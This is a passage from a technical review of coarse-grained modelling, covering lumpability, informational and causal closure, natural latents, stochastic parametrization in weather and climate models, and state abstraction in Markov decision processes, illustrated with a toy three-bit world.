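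In a further experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted 64 steps ahead directly and others worked through 16 stages. As computing power increased, epiplexity first rose and then abruptly fell. This is probably because the direct networks learned more and more shortcuts about the moving patterns, until there was enough computation to simulate the rule itself. An agent with too little computing capacity to simulate the rule may therefore need more storage for its model than one that can. Finzi and colleagues consider the fall in epiplexity unusual, and expect more computation to reveal more structure in most natural data.

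Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that the epiplexity of simulated price paths can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code.

For natural data, the team compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, with a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess. The images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random detail such as exact pixel values. To estimate epiplexity at larger scales, the team used published formulas for how loss falls with more data. With unlimited computation, the fitted values imply about 90 billion bits of epiplexity for a trillion tokens of text and 5 billion for a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images. These figures are extrapolations from the rougher, prequential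 method.

### Structure and usefulness

Finzi and colleagues suggest that training on data with more epiplexity may prepare a network better for new tasks, because the network can reuse what it has learned. They tested this by training networks on chess games in two formats. The first gave the moves followed by the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. The second gave the final position first, so the network had to infer how the game had reached it. The second format produced higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, both groups of networks did about equally well on chess puzzles, but those trained on the second format were better at judging which side was ahead.

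A method for selecting training text gave a similar result. Jiang and colleagues had found that a language model with 1.3 billion parameters did better on other tasks when the method favored text on which the loss was falling fastest. Finzi and colleagues found that this selection also raised the prequential estimate of epiplexity. This is partly expected, because the estimate measures how much the loss falls.

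These results make it plausible that epiplexity is linked to usefulness, but one of the two chess tasks showed no advantage, and neither comparison isolates epiplexity as the cause. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity counts structure regardless of its content, and that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. In the three-bit world, bits that describe the irrelevant light count towards epiplexity as much as bits that describe the season.

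## Testing whether coarse variables follow laws of their own

To forecast many steps ahead, an agent has to feed its model's output back in as the next input. That output contains only the coarse variables, so the method fails if predicting them requires detail that the model has dropped. Most coarse variables do require some of that detail. The season in the three-bit world is an exception, because it changes with probability 0.1 whatever the light and the coin are doing.

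### Strong and weak lumpability

The standard test for Markov processes comes from John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, who also coined the term "lumpability", as *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) notes. Sort the detailed states into blocks, one for each coarse state. The process is strongly lumpable if, for any two states i and i′ in the same block and every block B,

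Σ P(i → j) = Σ P(i′ → j), summed over the states j in B.

If, within every block, all detailed states have the same total probability of entering each of the other blocks, then the coarse process is a Markov process, with the same transition probabilities however the world starts.

The season passes this test. Another coarse variable is "yes" when the season and the light are both 1, and "no" otherwise.

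| Season, light | Coarse value | Chance of "yes" at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |
| 1, 0 | No | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 |
| 0, 1 | No | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 |
| 1, 1 | Yes | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 |

The test fails because the three kinds of "no" have very different chances of becoming "yes". Someone who sees only the coarse variable would notice this as memory, meaning that the variable's past values help to predict its next one. Just after a "yes" turns into a "no", the chance of another "yes" is 9.1%, because usually only the season has changed. As the run of "no" gets longer, the light is more likely to be 0, and the chance falls towards 0.95%. The full world has no such memory, because its past doesn't improve predictions once the present state is known.

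An exact predictor that sees only "yes" and "no" would have to count runs of any length, as with the simple nonunifilar source. Dropping detail has therefore made exact prediction harder, because the coarse variable has infinitely many causal states while the three-bit world has four.

An agent could ignore this memory and use the average transition probabilities, 0.036 from "no" to "yes" and 0.891 from "yes" to "yes". It would then forecast a 79.8% chance of "yes" two steps after a "yes", close to the true 80.4%, but a 41% chance ten steps after, when the true figure is 50%.

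Weak lumpability requires only that the coarse process be Markov for at least one choice of starting probabilities. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a four-state example that amounts to a machine that tosses a fair coin one step ahead, displaying the present toss and hiding the next. If all four combinations of displayed and hidden tosses are equally likely at the start, the display looks like an ordinary fair coin, which is trivially Markov, though anyone who can see inside the machine knows the next toss with certainty. If the machine starts with a known hidden toss, the next display is certain, so the coarse law depends on the starting probabilities.

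### Measuring the missing information

Informational closure turns the test into a quantity. Write X for the detailed state, Z for the coarse state and Z′ for the next coarse state. The coarse variable is informationally closed if the detail adds no information about its future once its present value is known:

I(Z′; X | Z) = H(Z′|Z) − H(Z′|X) = 0.

Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost introduced the idea in 2006 to measure how autonomous an organism is from its environment. For a Markov process in which every state has positive probability, the condition is the same as strong lumpability, since the information is zero only when all the states in a block give the same forecast. When the condition fails, the formula measures the leak in bits, which is 0.031 bits per step for the "yes" variable.

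Some of those bits may be available from the coarse variable's own past. Rosas and colleagues use a chain of inequalities to separate the two sources:

H(Z′|Z) ≥ H(Z′|past of Z) ≥ H(Z′|X).

For the "yes" variable, the three values are 0.293, 0.278 and 0.262 bits. An agent that remembers the whole coarse history recovers about 0.015 bits, and the remaining 0.016 can come only from the dropped detail. Under strong lumpability, all three values are equal. In the coin machine, started with equal probabilities, the coarse history provides no information and the dropped detail provides a full bit.

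### Where the conditions come apart

Pfante, Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost (2014) compared four ways to define precisely when a level of description is closed. *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) lists four such conditions. Two are informational closure and the Markov property. A third is that a coarse law exists which gives the same result as applying the detailed law and then aggregating. The fourth is that aggregating and then observing the coarse process gives the same result as observing the detailed process and then aggregating.

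The coin machine is Markov at the coarse level without being informationally closed. A coarse variable can also be closed without being Markov if closure lets the agent use the whole coarse past, as Rosas and colleagues define it. In one of their examples, a system cycles through states a, b, c and d, and an observer sees A for the first two and B for the others, which gives the sequence AABBAABB... The last two symbols determine the next one, so the hidden state adds no information to the coarse history. But one symbol alone leaves the next completely uncertain, so the coarse process isn't Markov. Another of their examples needs two past symbols and still leaks at least 0.18 bits, so adding memory doesn't always close a coarse variable.

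A variable can also be sufficient for a particular forecast without determining its own next value. *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction* (2026) draws this distinction in a deterministic model of five competing agents. In the simpler four-state cycle, a variable that merges d with a, and b with c, always determines the next observed symbol. But d leads to a, which is in the same block, while a leads to b, which is in the other. An agent that stored this variable would predict the next symbol perfectly but could not predict the one after.

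Two states may be unsafe to merge even if an observer would see the same futures with the same probabilities from both. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) proves this with a seven-state process. From one state, a coin toss happens at the second step. From the other, the toss happens at the first step, but the result stays hidden until the second. After one step, the detailed states therefore differ, because the result is already fixed only in the second case. Causal states avoid this problem because they group observed histories, and the observer cannot see the hidden result.

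### Causal and computational closure

Rosas and colleagues apply closure to the idea of software. A program that executes c = a + b gives the same answer whatever the individual electrons in the transistors are doing. They look for levels with this independence in natural systems by comparing two minimal predictors of the coarse future. One uses only the coarse past, and its states are the coarse process's causal states. The other uses the detailed past. A level is causally closed if the two predictors have the same states, apart from their labels.

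For the "yes" variable, the predictor that sees the detail needs four states and the one that sees only the coarse past needs infinitely many, so the level isn't causally closed. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure is equivalent to informational closure when the agent can use the coarse past. This fits the fact that the smallest exact predictor is unique. If the coarse past predicts as well as the detailed past, the two predictors must be essentially the same.

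Computational closure requires each causal state of the coarse process to be a group of the detailed process's causal states. If the coarse variable depends only on the present detailed state, causal closure implies computational closure. The converse is false, as the coin machine shows. Its display has a single causal state, which contains all the causal states of the detailed process, so the display is computationally closed even though it leaks one bit per step.

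Causal closure, as defined, does not always describe cause and effect. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the result covers interventions only if the detailed description includes the whole system. Otherwise it concerns the best available prediction. They also assume, to explore the consequences, that causal closure is enough for a process to count as software-like. *Emergence* (2025), which discusses the concept across several sciences, questions how the three closures relate to novelty, another common definition of emergence.

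### Searching for closed variables

The eight states of the three-bit world can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Adding one more bit raises that number to over ten billion. Rosas and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an agent can search among groupings of causal states instead. The three-bit world has four causal states, which can be grouped in only 15 ways. Five of these groupings are strongly lumpable. One keeps all four states apart, one merges them all, and the other three group them by season, by light, and by whether the season and the light match.

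The last of these, the match, persists with probability 0.892 whatever the detailed state, so it follows a law of its own, but it carries no information about which action is rewarded. Merging all states into one always passes the test too, as does keeping only the coin. A search for closure alone can therefore produce a useless model.

The agent can avoid this by starting with a distinction it needs and splitting blocks only where necessary. If it starts with "yes" and "no", it has to split "no" into three because the probabilities in the table are unequal. The resulting four blocks record the season and the light and ignore the coin, and they pass the test, so the procedure stops. This is much faster than trying every grouping, but it still requires the table of transition probabilities, which would be enormous for a 20-bit world.

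Realistic systems rarely have exact closure, so researchers also look for approximate closure. *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) studies a model in which people can repeatedly catch an infection that spreads through a network. Its method merges states by treating people as interchangeable if their network surroundings are alike out to a chosen distance. On random networks of 10 people, increasing this distance reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and coarse processes but left fewer states to merge. Fairly short distances gave satisfactory accuracy.

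Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, search for variables with the smallest leak at each level of detail. They measure the leak by transfer entropy, the information that the detailed past adds about the next coarse value when the coarse past is already known. For the "yes" variable, this is the 0.016 bits left over. If the system has an environment, they also condition on the environment's past. A variable is dynamically independent when the transfer entropy is zero. For example, the average position and total momentum of an isolated galaxy can be predicted perfectly from their own past values, without any data on individual stars. An arbitrary summary of the stars would almost certainly not be dynamically independent.

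Barnett and Seth work out how to do this search in linear systems, where each coarse variable is a weighted sum of detailed ones. Reducing 20 variables to 5 means searching a space of 75 dimensions. No formula for the minimum is known, and numerical searches tend to stop at local optima, where no small change improves the result. Barnett and Seth consider these local optima interesting in their own right, since each may be a different useful view of the system. That is reasonable for a scientist exploring data, but an agent that needs one good model still has to choose among them. A small leak also doesn't guarantee good forecasts, because pure noise is dynamically independent.

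### Accuracy and the work of computing

Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, address the choice by starting from what someone wants to predict. Their method, state-space compression, takes as given the detailed process, an observable of interest, a measure of error, and weights for how much errors at different future times matter. The designer then chooses three things:

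1. a map from detailed states to coarse states;
2. a law by which the coarse state evolves;
3. a rule that turns the coarse state into a prediction of the observable.

The best choice minimizes the sum of prediction error, the computation needed to run the law and the rule, and the effort of measuring the initial state. If the observable is the center of mass of a flock of birds, for example, a model that tracks every bird could waste computation.

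This framework doesn't require closure. Suppose an agent in the three-bit world wants to predict the "yes" variable. A two-state model is only 0.031 bits worse than full detail at the next step, but its forecast ten steps after a "yes" is wrong by almost ten percentage points. A four-state model that tracks the season and the light is exact, but it needs another bit of storage and more computation. The two-state model may be better if only the next step matters, and the four-state model may be better if the agent plans far ahead. The two-state model would fail a strict lumpability test in either case.

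The answer also depends on how the designer measures computation. Wolpert and colleagues let the measure vary with the problem, so two designers can reach different answers about the same system. Designers of weather and climate models often keep variables whose future depends on details the model omits, and add memory or noise terms to compensate. Bisimulation extends lumpability by adding rewards and actions.

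### Whether different agents would use the same variables

Since several variables can be closed at once, two agents could each have a workable model and still share no concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can guarantee that its concepts are translatable into another's. Their agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables, meaning variables that neither agent observes directly. A latent variable Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

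- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately satisfies both conditions. Any sizable region of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in a distant one.

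Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that Bob could use to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of Bob's latent (mediation), but both still give the same value for Alice's latent (redundancy). Two independent variables are certain to give the same value only if that value is already fixed, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's.

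Naturalness is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

The results still hold approximately when the conditions are slightly violated. If Bob's latent fails mediation by ε₁ bits and Alice's fails redundancy by at most ε₂, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂. In a numerical example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The majority result is nearly always the same in both batches, so its redundancy error is only 0.058 bits. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result.

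A natural latent doesn't always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell emphasize. The three-bit world has no good natural latent between successive steps. The season and the light together satisfy mediation exactly, but the next step leaves 0.55 bits of uncertainty about their present values. The light alone has a redundancy error of only 0.081 bits but fails mediation by 0.531 bits, because the season at one step also helps predict the season at the next. If the light repeated with probability 0.9999, it would be nearly natural between states 20 steps apart, with a redundancy error of about 0.02 bits and a mediation error of about 0.0001 bits, because seasons that far apart are almost independent. But the natural latent would then be the light, which doesn't affect the payoff.

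The assumptions about the agents are also demanding. Alice and Bob must agree on which parts of the world to compare and must make identical predictions about them. Bob's model must also account, at least approximately, for everything those parts have in common. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and the agents still have to find it.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that limited agents will often converge on natural latents anyway, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that connects the two parts. They offer this as an intuition and don't prove it. As evidence for convergence in general, they point out that children learn words from a handful of examples and that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This suggests that agents often share concepts, but doesn't establish that those concepts are natural latents.

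Limited capacity can itself violate the assumptions. If one agent in the three-bit world uses its only bit for the season and another uses it for the light, they make different predictions about the next step. Neither bit is a function of the other, so neither can be translated into the other.

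## Representing unresolved detail in weather and climate models

A weather or climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores one value each for temperature, wind and humidity in every box. The boxes are about 9 km wide in the global forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and often several times wider in climate models. Convection, the rise of warm, moist air that produces thunderstorms, takes place in currents narrower than a box. The box averages fail the closure test because their next values depend on what happens inside the boxes.

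Ignoring convection would make the model err in a consistent direction. Suppose half of a box contains air with 12 grams of water vapor per kilogram, rising at 1 meter per second, and the other half contains air with 8 grams per kilogram, sinking at the same speed. The average vertical wind is zero, so a model that multiplies the average wind by the average moisture calculates no upward transport. But the rising air carries up more moisture than the sinking air brings down, so the net upward transport is (12 − 8)/2 = 2 units. A model that omits this transport would leave the upper air too dry wherever there is convection.

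A parametrization is a formula that estimates the effects of unresolved detail from the averages over each grid box. A deterministic parametrization gives the average effect, while a stochastic one draws a random value from the range of possible effects.

### The exact equation for the coarse variables

Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig found a general way to rewrite the equations of a detailed system around its coarse variables. Gottwald, Crommelin and Franzke (2016), in *Stochastic Climate Theory*, introduce it with one coarse variable, x, and one dropped variable, y. Suppose x changes at the rate αx + βy and y at the rate γx − λy. Solving the second equation for y and substituting the result into the first gives

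dx/dt = αx(t) + βγ ∫₀ᵗ e^(−λ(t−s)) x(s) ds + βe^(−λt) y(0).

The first term depends only on the present value of x. The integral is a memory term, which captures how earlier values of x still affect x through their effect on y. The last term depends on the starting value of y, which is missing from the coarse model, so the model has to treat this term as noise.

The equation has the same three terms for nonlinear systems and is still exact. But the memory and noise terms are then usually too hard to compute, so the equation saves no work until someone approximates them.

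The memory term simplifies when the dropped variable responds quickly. If λ = 10, the influence of a past value of x falls below 1% within half a time unit. If x hardly changes in that time, the integral is close to x/λ, and the modeler can merge the memory term with the first term.

The noise is simpler if the dropped variables are also chaotic, because they then give x many nearly independent pushes before x changes much. The average push becomes a fixed correction, and by the central limit theorem the sum of the deviations is approximately Gaussian. A modeler can therefore use white noise, which is independent from one moment to the next. A very large number of weakly connected variables can have the same effect even if they change no faster than x.

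These results hold exactly only in the limit of infinitely fast or infinitely many dropped variables, but Gottwald and colleagues report that reduced models often remain reliable when the dropped variables are only moderately faster than the rest. The rigorous proofs they review for chaotic systems don't cover the general case in which the slow variables also influence the fast ones, as they do in the atmosphere. *Mathematical and Physical Ideas for Climate Science* (2013) warns that climate modelers usually drop the memory term, although it could matter a great deal for clouds, which don't evolve much faster than the flow around them.

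When the effect of past states on the coarse motion can't be ignored, a modeler can account for it by adding variables. Gottwald and colleagues describe giving the unexplained part of the motion its own equation, then doing the same for whatever that equation leaves unexplained, until the remainder looks like white noise. The model uses more storage to make up for the dropped detail.

### Lorenz's two-scale system

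In the real atmosphere, nobody can compare a parametrization with a complete record of what it replaces. Edward Lorenz proposed a small chaotic system in 1996 that makes this possible. It has K large-scale variables X arranged in a circle, like weather around a line of latitude, and each one interacts with J small, fast variables Y:

dX_k/dt = F − X_k + X_(k−1)(X_(k+1) − X_(k−2)) − (hc/b) Σ_j Y_(j,k)

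dY_(j,k)/dt = c [(h/b) X_k − Y_(j,k) + b Y_(j+1,k)(Y_(j−1,k) − Y_(j+2,k))]

The products describe exchanges between neighbors, the terms −X_k and −Y_(j,k) are damping, and F is a constant driving force. The parameter h sets how strongly the two scales are coupled, b is their ratio of size, and c is their ratio of speed. One time unit corresponds to about five days of weather.

Arnold, Moroz and Palmer (2012), in *Stochastic Parametrisations and Model Uncertainty in the Lorenz '96 System*, used K = 8 and J = 32, so the full system has 264 variables. Their forecast model keeps only the eight Xs and has to estimate the last term of the first equation, which they call U. They ran the full system, worked out U at each step from the change in X, and fitted a cubic curve. For c = 10 it is

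U = 0.341 + 1.30X − 0.0136X² − 0.00235X³.

When X is 5, this deterministic parametrization supplies about 6.2. The true values scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of about 2, because many arrangements of the Ys are compatible with the same X. To represent the scatter, Arnold and colleagues add a random term e that carries over from one step to the next:

e(t) = φe(t − Δt) + σ√(1 − φ²) z(t),

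where z is a fresh Gaussian random number with variance 1. The measured values for c = 10 are φ = 0.986 and σ = 1.99, with a time step of 0.005. A deviation therefore takes about 49 steps to shrink by half, which is a little over a day of weather. Setting φ to zero gives white noise of the same size.

### Ensemble spread as a test

An ensemble is a set of forecasts from the same model that differ in their starting conditions, their random numbers or both. If the members are as plausible as the real outcome, the real outcome should lie about as far from the ensemble average as a typical member does. An ensemble is underdispersive if its errors are larger than its spread, so its forecasts are overconfident.

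Arnold and colleagues made 40-member forecasts from 300 starting points. Every member started from the exact true values of X, so all the error came from the model. Adding white noise to the cubic improved the three-day forecasts, and persistent noise improved them further. By a score based on log loss, the cubic alone did worse than a forecast that always gave the long-run frequencies. Persistent noise also brought the ensemble's spread closer to its error and made the model's long-run distribution of X more accurate. An ensemble of 40 different cubics, each with fixed coefficients, was less skillful and less reliable than the ensembles with persistent noise.

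The three-bit world shows why persistence matters. Suppose a model doesn't resolve the light and must forecast how many of the next 100 steps will have the light at 1. If it tosses a fair coin for each step, its ensemble has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The true standard deviation is about 38, because the real light repeats with probability 0.99 and so tends to stay at one value for a long time. The coin tosses have the right mean and variability at each step, but their deviations mostly cancel out over 100 steps.

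This agrees with earlier work by Daniel Wilks, who found in 2005 that independent noise did little to improve ensembles in the Lorenz system. In *"Superparameterization" and Statistical Emulation in the Lorenz '96 System*, Wilks later tested superparametrization, which runs a simplified model of the small scales inside each large-scale box. In atmospheric models, this makes a simulation 100 to 1,000 times slower. He then fitted a regression, which needs little computation, to only 20 outputs of the small-scale model and added persistent noise. The regression's average forecast had only slightly more error than the superparametrization's, and its ensembles were better calibrated than those of the superparametrization without noise.

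A useful forecast must do more than match its spread to its error. An ensemble that always gave the long-run frequencies would be perfectly reliable but would contain no information about the coming week. Arnold and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in forecasts with very large, persistent noise, which scored well for reliability but poorly for distinguishing one situation from another. Their results also suggest that reliable short forecasts are necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to simulate the long-run climate well.

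### Noise in operational forecasts

Klaus Hasselmann argued in 1976 that random weather could explain slow variations in climate. According to *Stochastic Parameterization* (Berner, Achatz and colleagues, 2015), he separated the slow ocean from the fast weather and derived an equation for the ocean alone, in which the weather appears as an average correction plus noise. The effects of the noise accumulate, so the ocean can drift slowly without a slowly changing cause. If independent daily pushes each raise or lower the ocean's temperature by 0.01 degrees, the typical change after 100 days is 0.1 degrees, ignoring damping.

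Random terms can also change the average. Berner and colleagues cite an experiment with random changes to humidity that averaged zero. Extra moisture was more likely to trigger convection than missing moisture was to suppress it, so the average effect was not zero.

ECMWF has used noise in its ensemble since 1998. Its first scheme, stochastically perturbed parametrization tendencies (SPPT), multiplied the combined output of the parametrizations by a random factor that varied gradually in space and time. Berner and colleagues report that SPPT, together with a scheme that returns some lost energy to the resolved flow, reduced excessive convection over the tropical western Pacific in seasonal forecasts. In an American climate model, sea temperatures in a region used to track El Niño had three times too much variability at periods of two to four years. Adding SPPT's noise reduced this variability,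 bringing it much closer to observations.

Forecasters usually increase the noise until the ensemble has enough spread, so critics suspect that any source of extra spread would help as much. Berner and colleagues reply that the benefits go beyond spread. The reduced variability in the El Niño region supports this, since extra spread alone would not explain it.

SPPT also changed the heating and moistening of the air without making matching changes to the rain and evaporation at the surface, so moisture and energy didn't balance. Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues, in *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP*, explain why ECMWF replaced it in November 2024 with stochastically perturbed parametrizations (SPP). SPP varies 27 uncertain quantities inside the individual formulas, so the surface flows change along with the air above. The imbalance under SPPT was on average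 at least ten times that of an unperturbed forecast, and SPP reduced it to about the unperturbed level.

Forecast scores mostly improved with SPP. Temperature forecasts in parts of the tropical upper air improved by around 10%, while tropical wind forecasts got 1 to 2% worse at some levels. For the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a large tropical weather pattern that lasts for weeks, SPPT had produced too much spread. SPP reduced the spread to match the forecast error, which hardly changed.

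SPP also increased the spread of near-surface wind by about 25% at two days. ECMWF later narrowed some of the random variations because the ensemble showed signs of excessive wind speeds (*Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*). *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) reports that, in this 2026 version, the average forecast of near-surface wind and rain improved by about 1%, but the ensemble scores fell by 1 to 3%, partly because of the smaller spread. Forecasts of moderate and heavy rain improved, but the model produced light rain too often. After more than 25 years of development, the right amount of noise still depends on the variable, and correcting it for one purpose can make another score worse.

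### Learned parametrizations

The cubic and the noise formula are simple guesses about the shape of U, so a neural network might learn a better one. *Machine Learning for Stochastic Parameterization* (2019) tested this in the Lorenz system with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce random samples that resemble its training data.

*Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus, 2026) compared the simple schemes with normalizing flows, networks that turn Gaussian random numbers into samples from a learned distribution. It also tested a Bayesian cubic, whose coefficients vary between ensemble members according to how uncertain they are. The table gives each model's Hellinger distance, which measures how far its long-run distribution of X is from the true one. It also gives each model's spread at lead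 times of one and two units.

| Parametrization | Hellinger distance | Ensemble spread |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0.0416 | Much too small |
| Bayesian cubic | 0.0417 | Much too small |
| Cubic with persistent noise | 0.0311 | Among the closest to the error |
| Flow using the present X, with persistent noise | 0.0570 | Among the closest to the error |
| Flow using present and past X, with persistent noise | 0.0715 | Much too small |

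The Bayesian cubic failed because there was enough data to determine its coefficients almost exactly, even though the actual effects still scatter around the average. The first flow made slightly smaller forecast errors than the cubic with persistent noise, but its long-run distribution was less accurate. Kühbacher and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate when the network's output feeds back into the flow. They also caution that the Lorenz system is nearly Gaussian, which favors simple formulas, so learned schemes may help more in a realistic atmosphere.

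The same feedback can make a model unstable. An error in the parametrization pushes the flow into a state that the training data didn't include, where the next error may be larger. Schemes that don't use neural networks can also have this problem. Arnold and colleagues' model became unstable when they set one kind of noise to more than twice its measured size. Gottwald and colleagues describe regression models with quadratic terms that were unstable in systems that should conserve energy. A good fit to recorded values of U therefore doesn't guarantee that the complete model will be stable.

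*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeuralGCM, a hybrid model in which a conventional solver moves air between boxes and a neural network supplies the unresolved effects. The network is trained together with the flow, and training penalizes forecast errors after many steps, so the network learns to limit errors that build up through feedback. NeuralGCM's ensemble forecasts were competitive with ECMWF's for up to 15 days, and some versions remained stable in simulations spanning decades.

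Fully learned forecasters drop the solver too. They predict the next set of box averages from earlier ones, after training on decades of past weather, so they also learn the effects of unresolved processes. In results published in 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 comparisons. That test used weather from 2019, so it doesn't show how GenCast compares with ECMWF's present system. ECMWF now runs its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physical one. However, Chevallier and colleagues note that both start from the same analysis, an estimate of the current weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with its physical model. AIFS therefore still depends on parametrizations for its starting point.

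### Compensating errors and changed climates

Tuning a model until its output looks right can leave it with several errors that cancel out. Wilks's small-scale model gives a clear example. He chose its parameters to minimize forecast error, and all of the ones that have a true value to compare with came out wrong:

| Parameter | True value | Tuned value |
|---|---|---|
| h, strength of coupling | 1 | 0.4 |
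| c, ratio of speeds | 10 | 18 |
| b, ratio of sizes | 10 | 7 |
| Small variables per box | 32 | 34 |
| hc/b, total coupling | 1.000 | 1.029 |

The forecasts are good because hc/b, the combination that matters most to the large scales, is nearly right. Correcting only c, from 18 to 10, would lower hc/b to 0.57 and probably make the forecasts worse. ECMWF faced a similar problem when it replaced SPPT. Leutbecher and colleagues explain that SPPT had partly offset some of the model's average errors, which grew without it. They still consider the change desirable because developers can now see the errors they need to fix.

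Errors that cancel in today's climate may not cancel in a warmer one, and any fitted relationship between coarse and dropped variables may likewise fail when conditions change. In the three-bit world, an agent that watches only whether season and light are both 1 finds that "no" turns into "yes" with probability 0.036. If the light then becomes stuck at 1, "no" can only mean that the season is 0, and the probability rises to 0.1. The fitted coarse law now underestimates this probability by a factor of almost three, even though the law governing the season hasn't changed.

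Learned models face the same risk. Kochkov and colleagues found that NeuralGCM didn't extrapolate to substantially different climates. Physical parametrizations may transfer better where they rely on laws that hold in any climate, such as conservation of energy, but nothing guarantees that their tuned constants will still be right. Forecasters can check a weekly or seasonal ensemble against what happened and adjust its noise, but they can't do this for a forecast of the climate in 2100.

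### Kilometer-scale grids

A more direct solution is to make the boxes small enough to resolve convection. Tim Palmer, a physicist and one of the main proponents of stochastic parametrization, says in an interview with State of the Planet (2023) that he sees no shortcut. He calls for an international center, like the particle physics laboratory CERN, to develop ultra-high-resolution climate models. Berner and colleagues provide some support for this, reporting that in one seasonal forecasting model SPPT reduced the average error in Pacific sea temperatures, but a finer grid reduced it more.

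The main obstacle to using a finer grid is computation. Halving the horizontal spacing produces four times as many boxes and usually requires time steps half as long, so it takes about eight times the work. Going from 9 km to 1 km would take about 9³ = 729 times the work, even with no extra vertical levels. Berner and colleagues point out that modelers could also use additional computing power to run more ensemble members or add missing processes, such as atmospheric chemistry.

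Finer grids would still leave some processes unresolved. Cloud droplets are far smaller than any planned grid box, and Berner and colleagues expect some form of parametrization to remain for the foreseeable future. They add that partly resolved processes create another difficulty. A box 100 km wide may contain so many convective currents that their average effect is predictable, but a box a few kilometers wide contains only a few. Their total effect therefore varies widely between boxes with the same averages, which makes a deterministic formula less accurate.

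ECMWF's experiments with a 4.4 km grid fit this view. Leutbecher and colleagues report that replacing SPPT with SPP improved forecasts of near-surface temperature and wind by 2 to 5%, so the way a model represents its uncertainty still matters at that scale. However, the experiment compared two stochastic schemes, so it doesn't show how well the model would perform without either. The case for finer grids is strongest for convection, where they would replace an uncertain formula with the equations of motion. For clouds and turbulence, finer grids would change what the parametrization has to represent, and modelers would have to refit it.

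## Choosing a model for acting rather than predicting

Suppose an agent in the three-bit world has one bit of storage and must choose its next action from memory, before it sees the next state. If it stores the light, its memory carries 0.919 bits of information about the next step, but it picks the rewarded action only half the time. If it stores the season, its memory carries 0.531 bits, but it picks the rewarded action 90% of the time. With a reward of 1 for each correct choice, storing the season earns 0.9 per step on average, compared with 0.5 for the light, even though the light is the better predictor.

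Trial and error may not lead the agent from the first memory to the second. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) splits an agent into a rule for updating memory and a rule for choosing actions, and shows that each can be the best response to the other even when the two perform poorly together. For example, an agent that stores the light but ignores it when acting has to change both rules at once to improve. Changing only the action rule gains nothing because the light doesn't help, and changing only the memory rule gains nothing because the agent's actions would ignore the season too.

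### Merging states in a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions and rewards to a Markov process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now. The optimal action value Q(s,a) is the expected total of discounted rewards when the agent takes action a and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

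Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′.

If an agent in the three-bit world can see the current state before it acts, it earns 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, these rewards add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. One wrong choice loses 1, so in every state one action is worth 10 and the other 9, and the season determines which action is worth 10.

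A state abstraction is a coarse-graining of an MDP's states. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five types, drawing on a unified treatment by Li and colleagues (2006). Three of them show the main choices.

| Two states may merge if they have | What the merged model preserves | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| The same rewards and the same chance of entering each block, for every action (bisimulation) | The value of every policy that treats merged states alike | Details that never affect reward |
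| The same optimal action values | The value of each action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | When rewards arrive and where actions lead |
| The same optimal action | The best choice in each state | How good that choice is |

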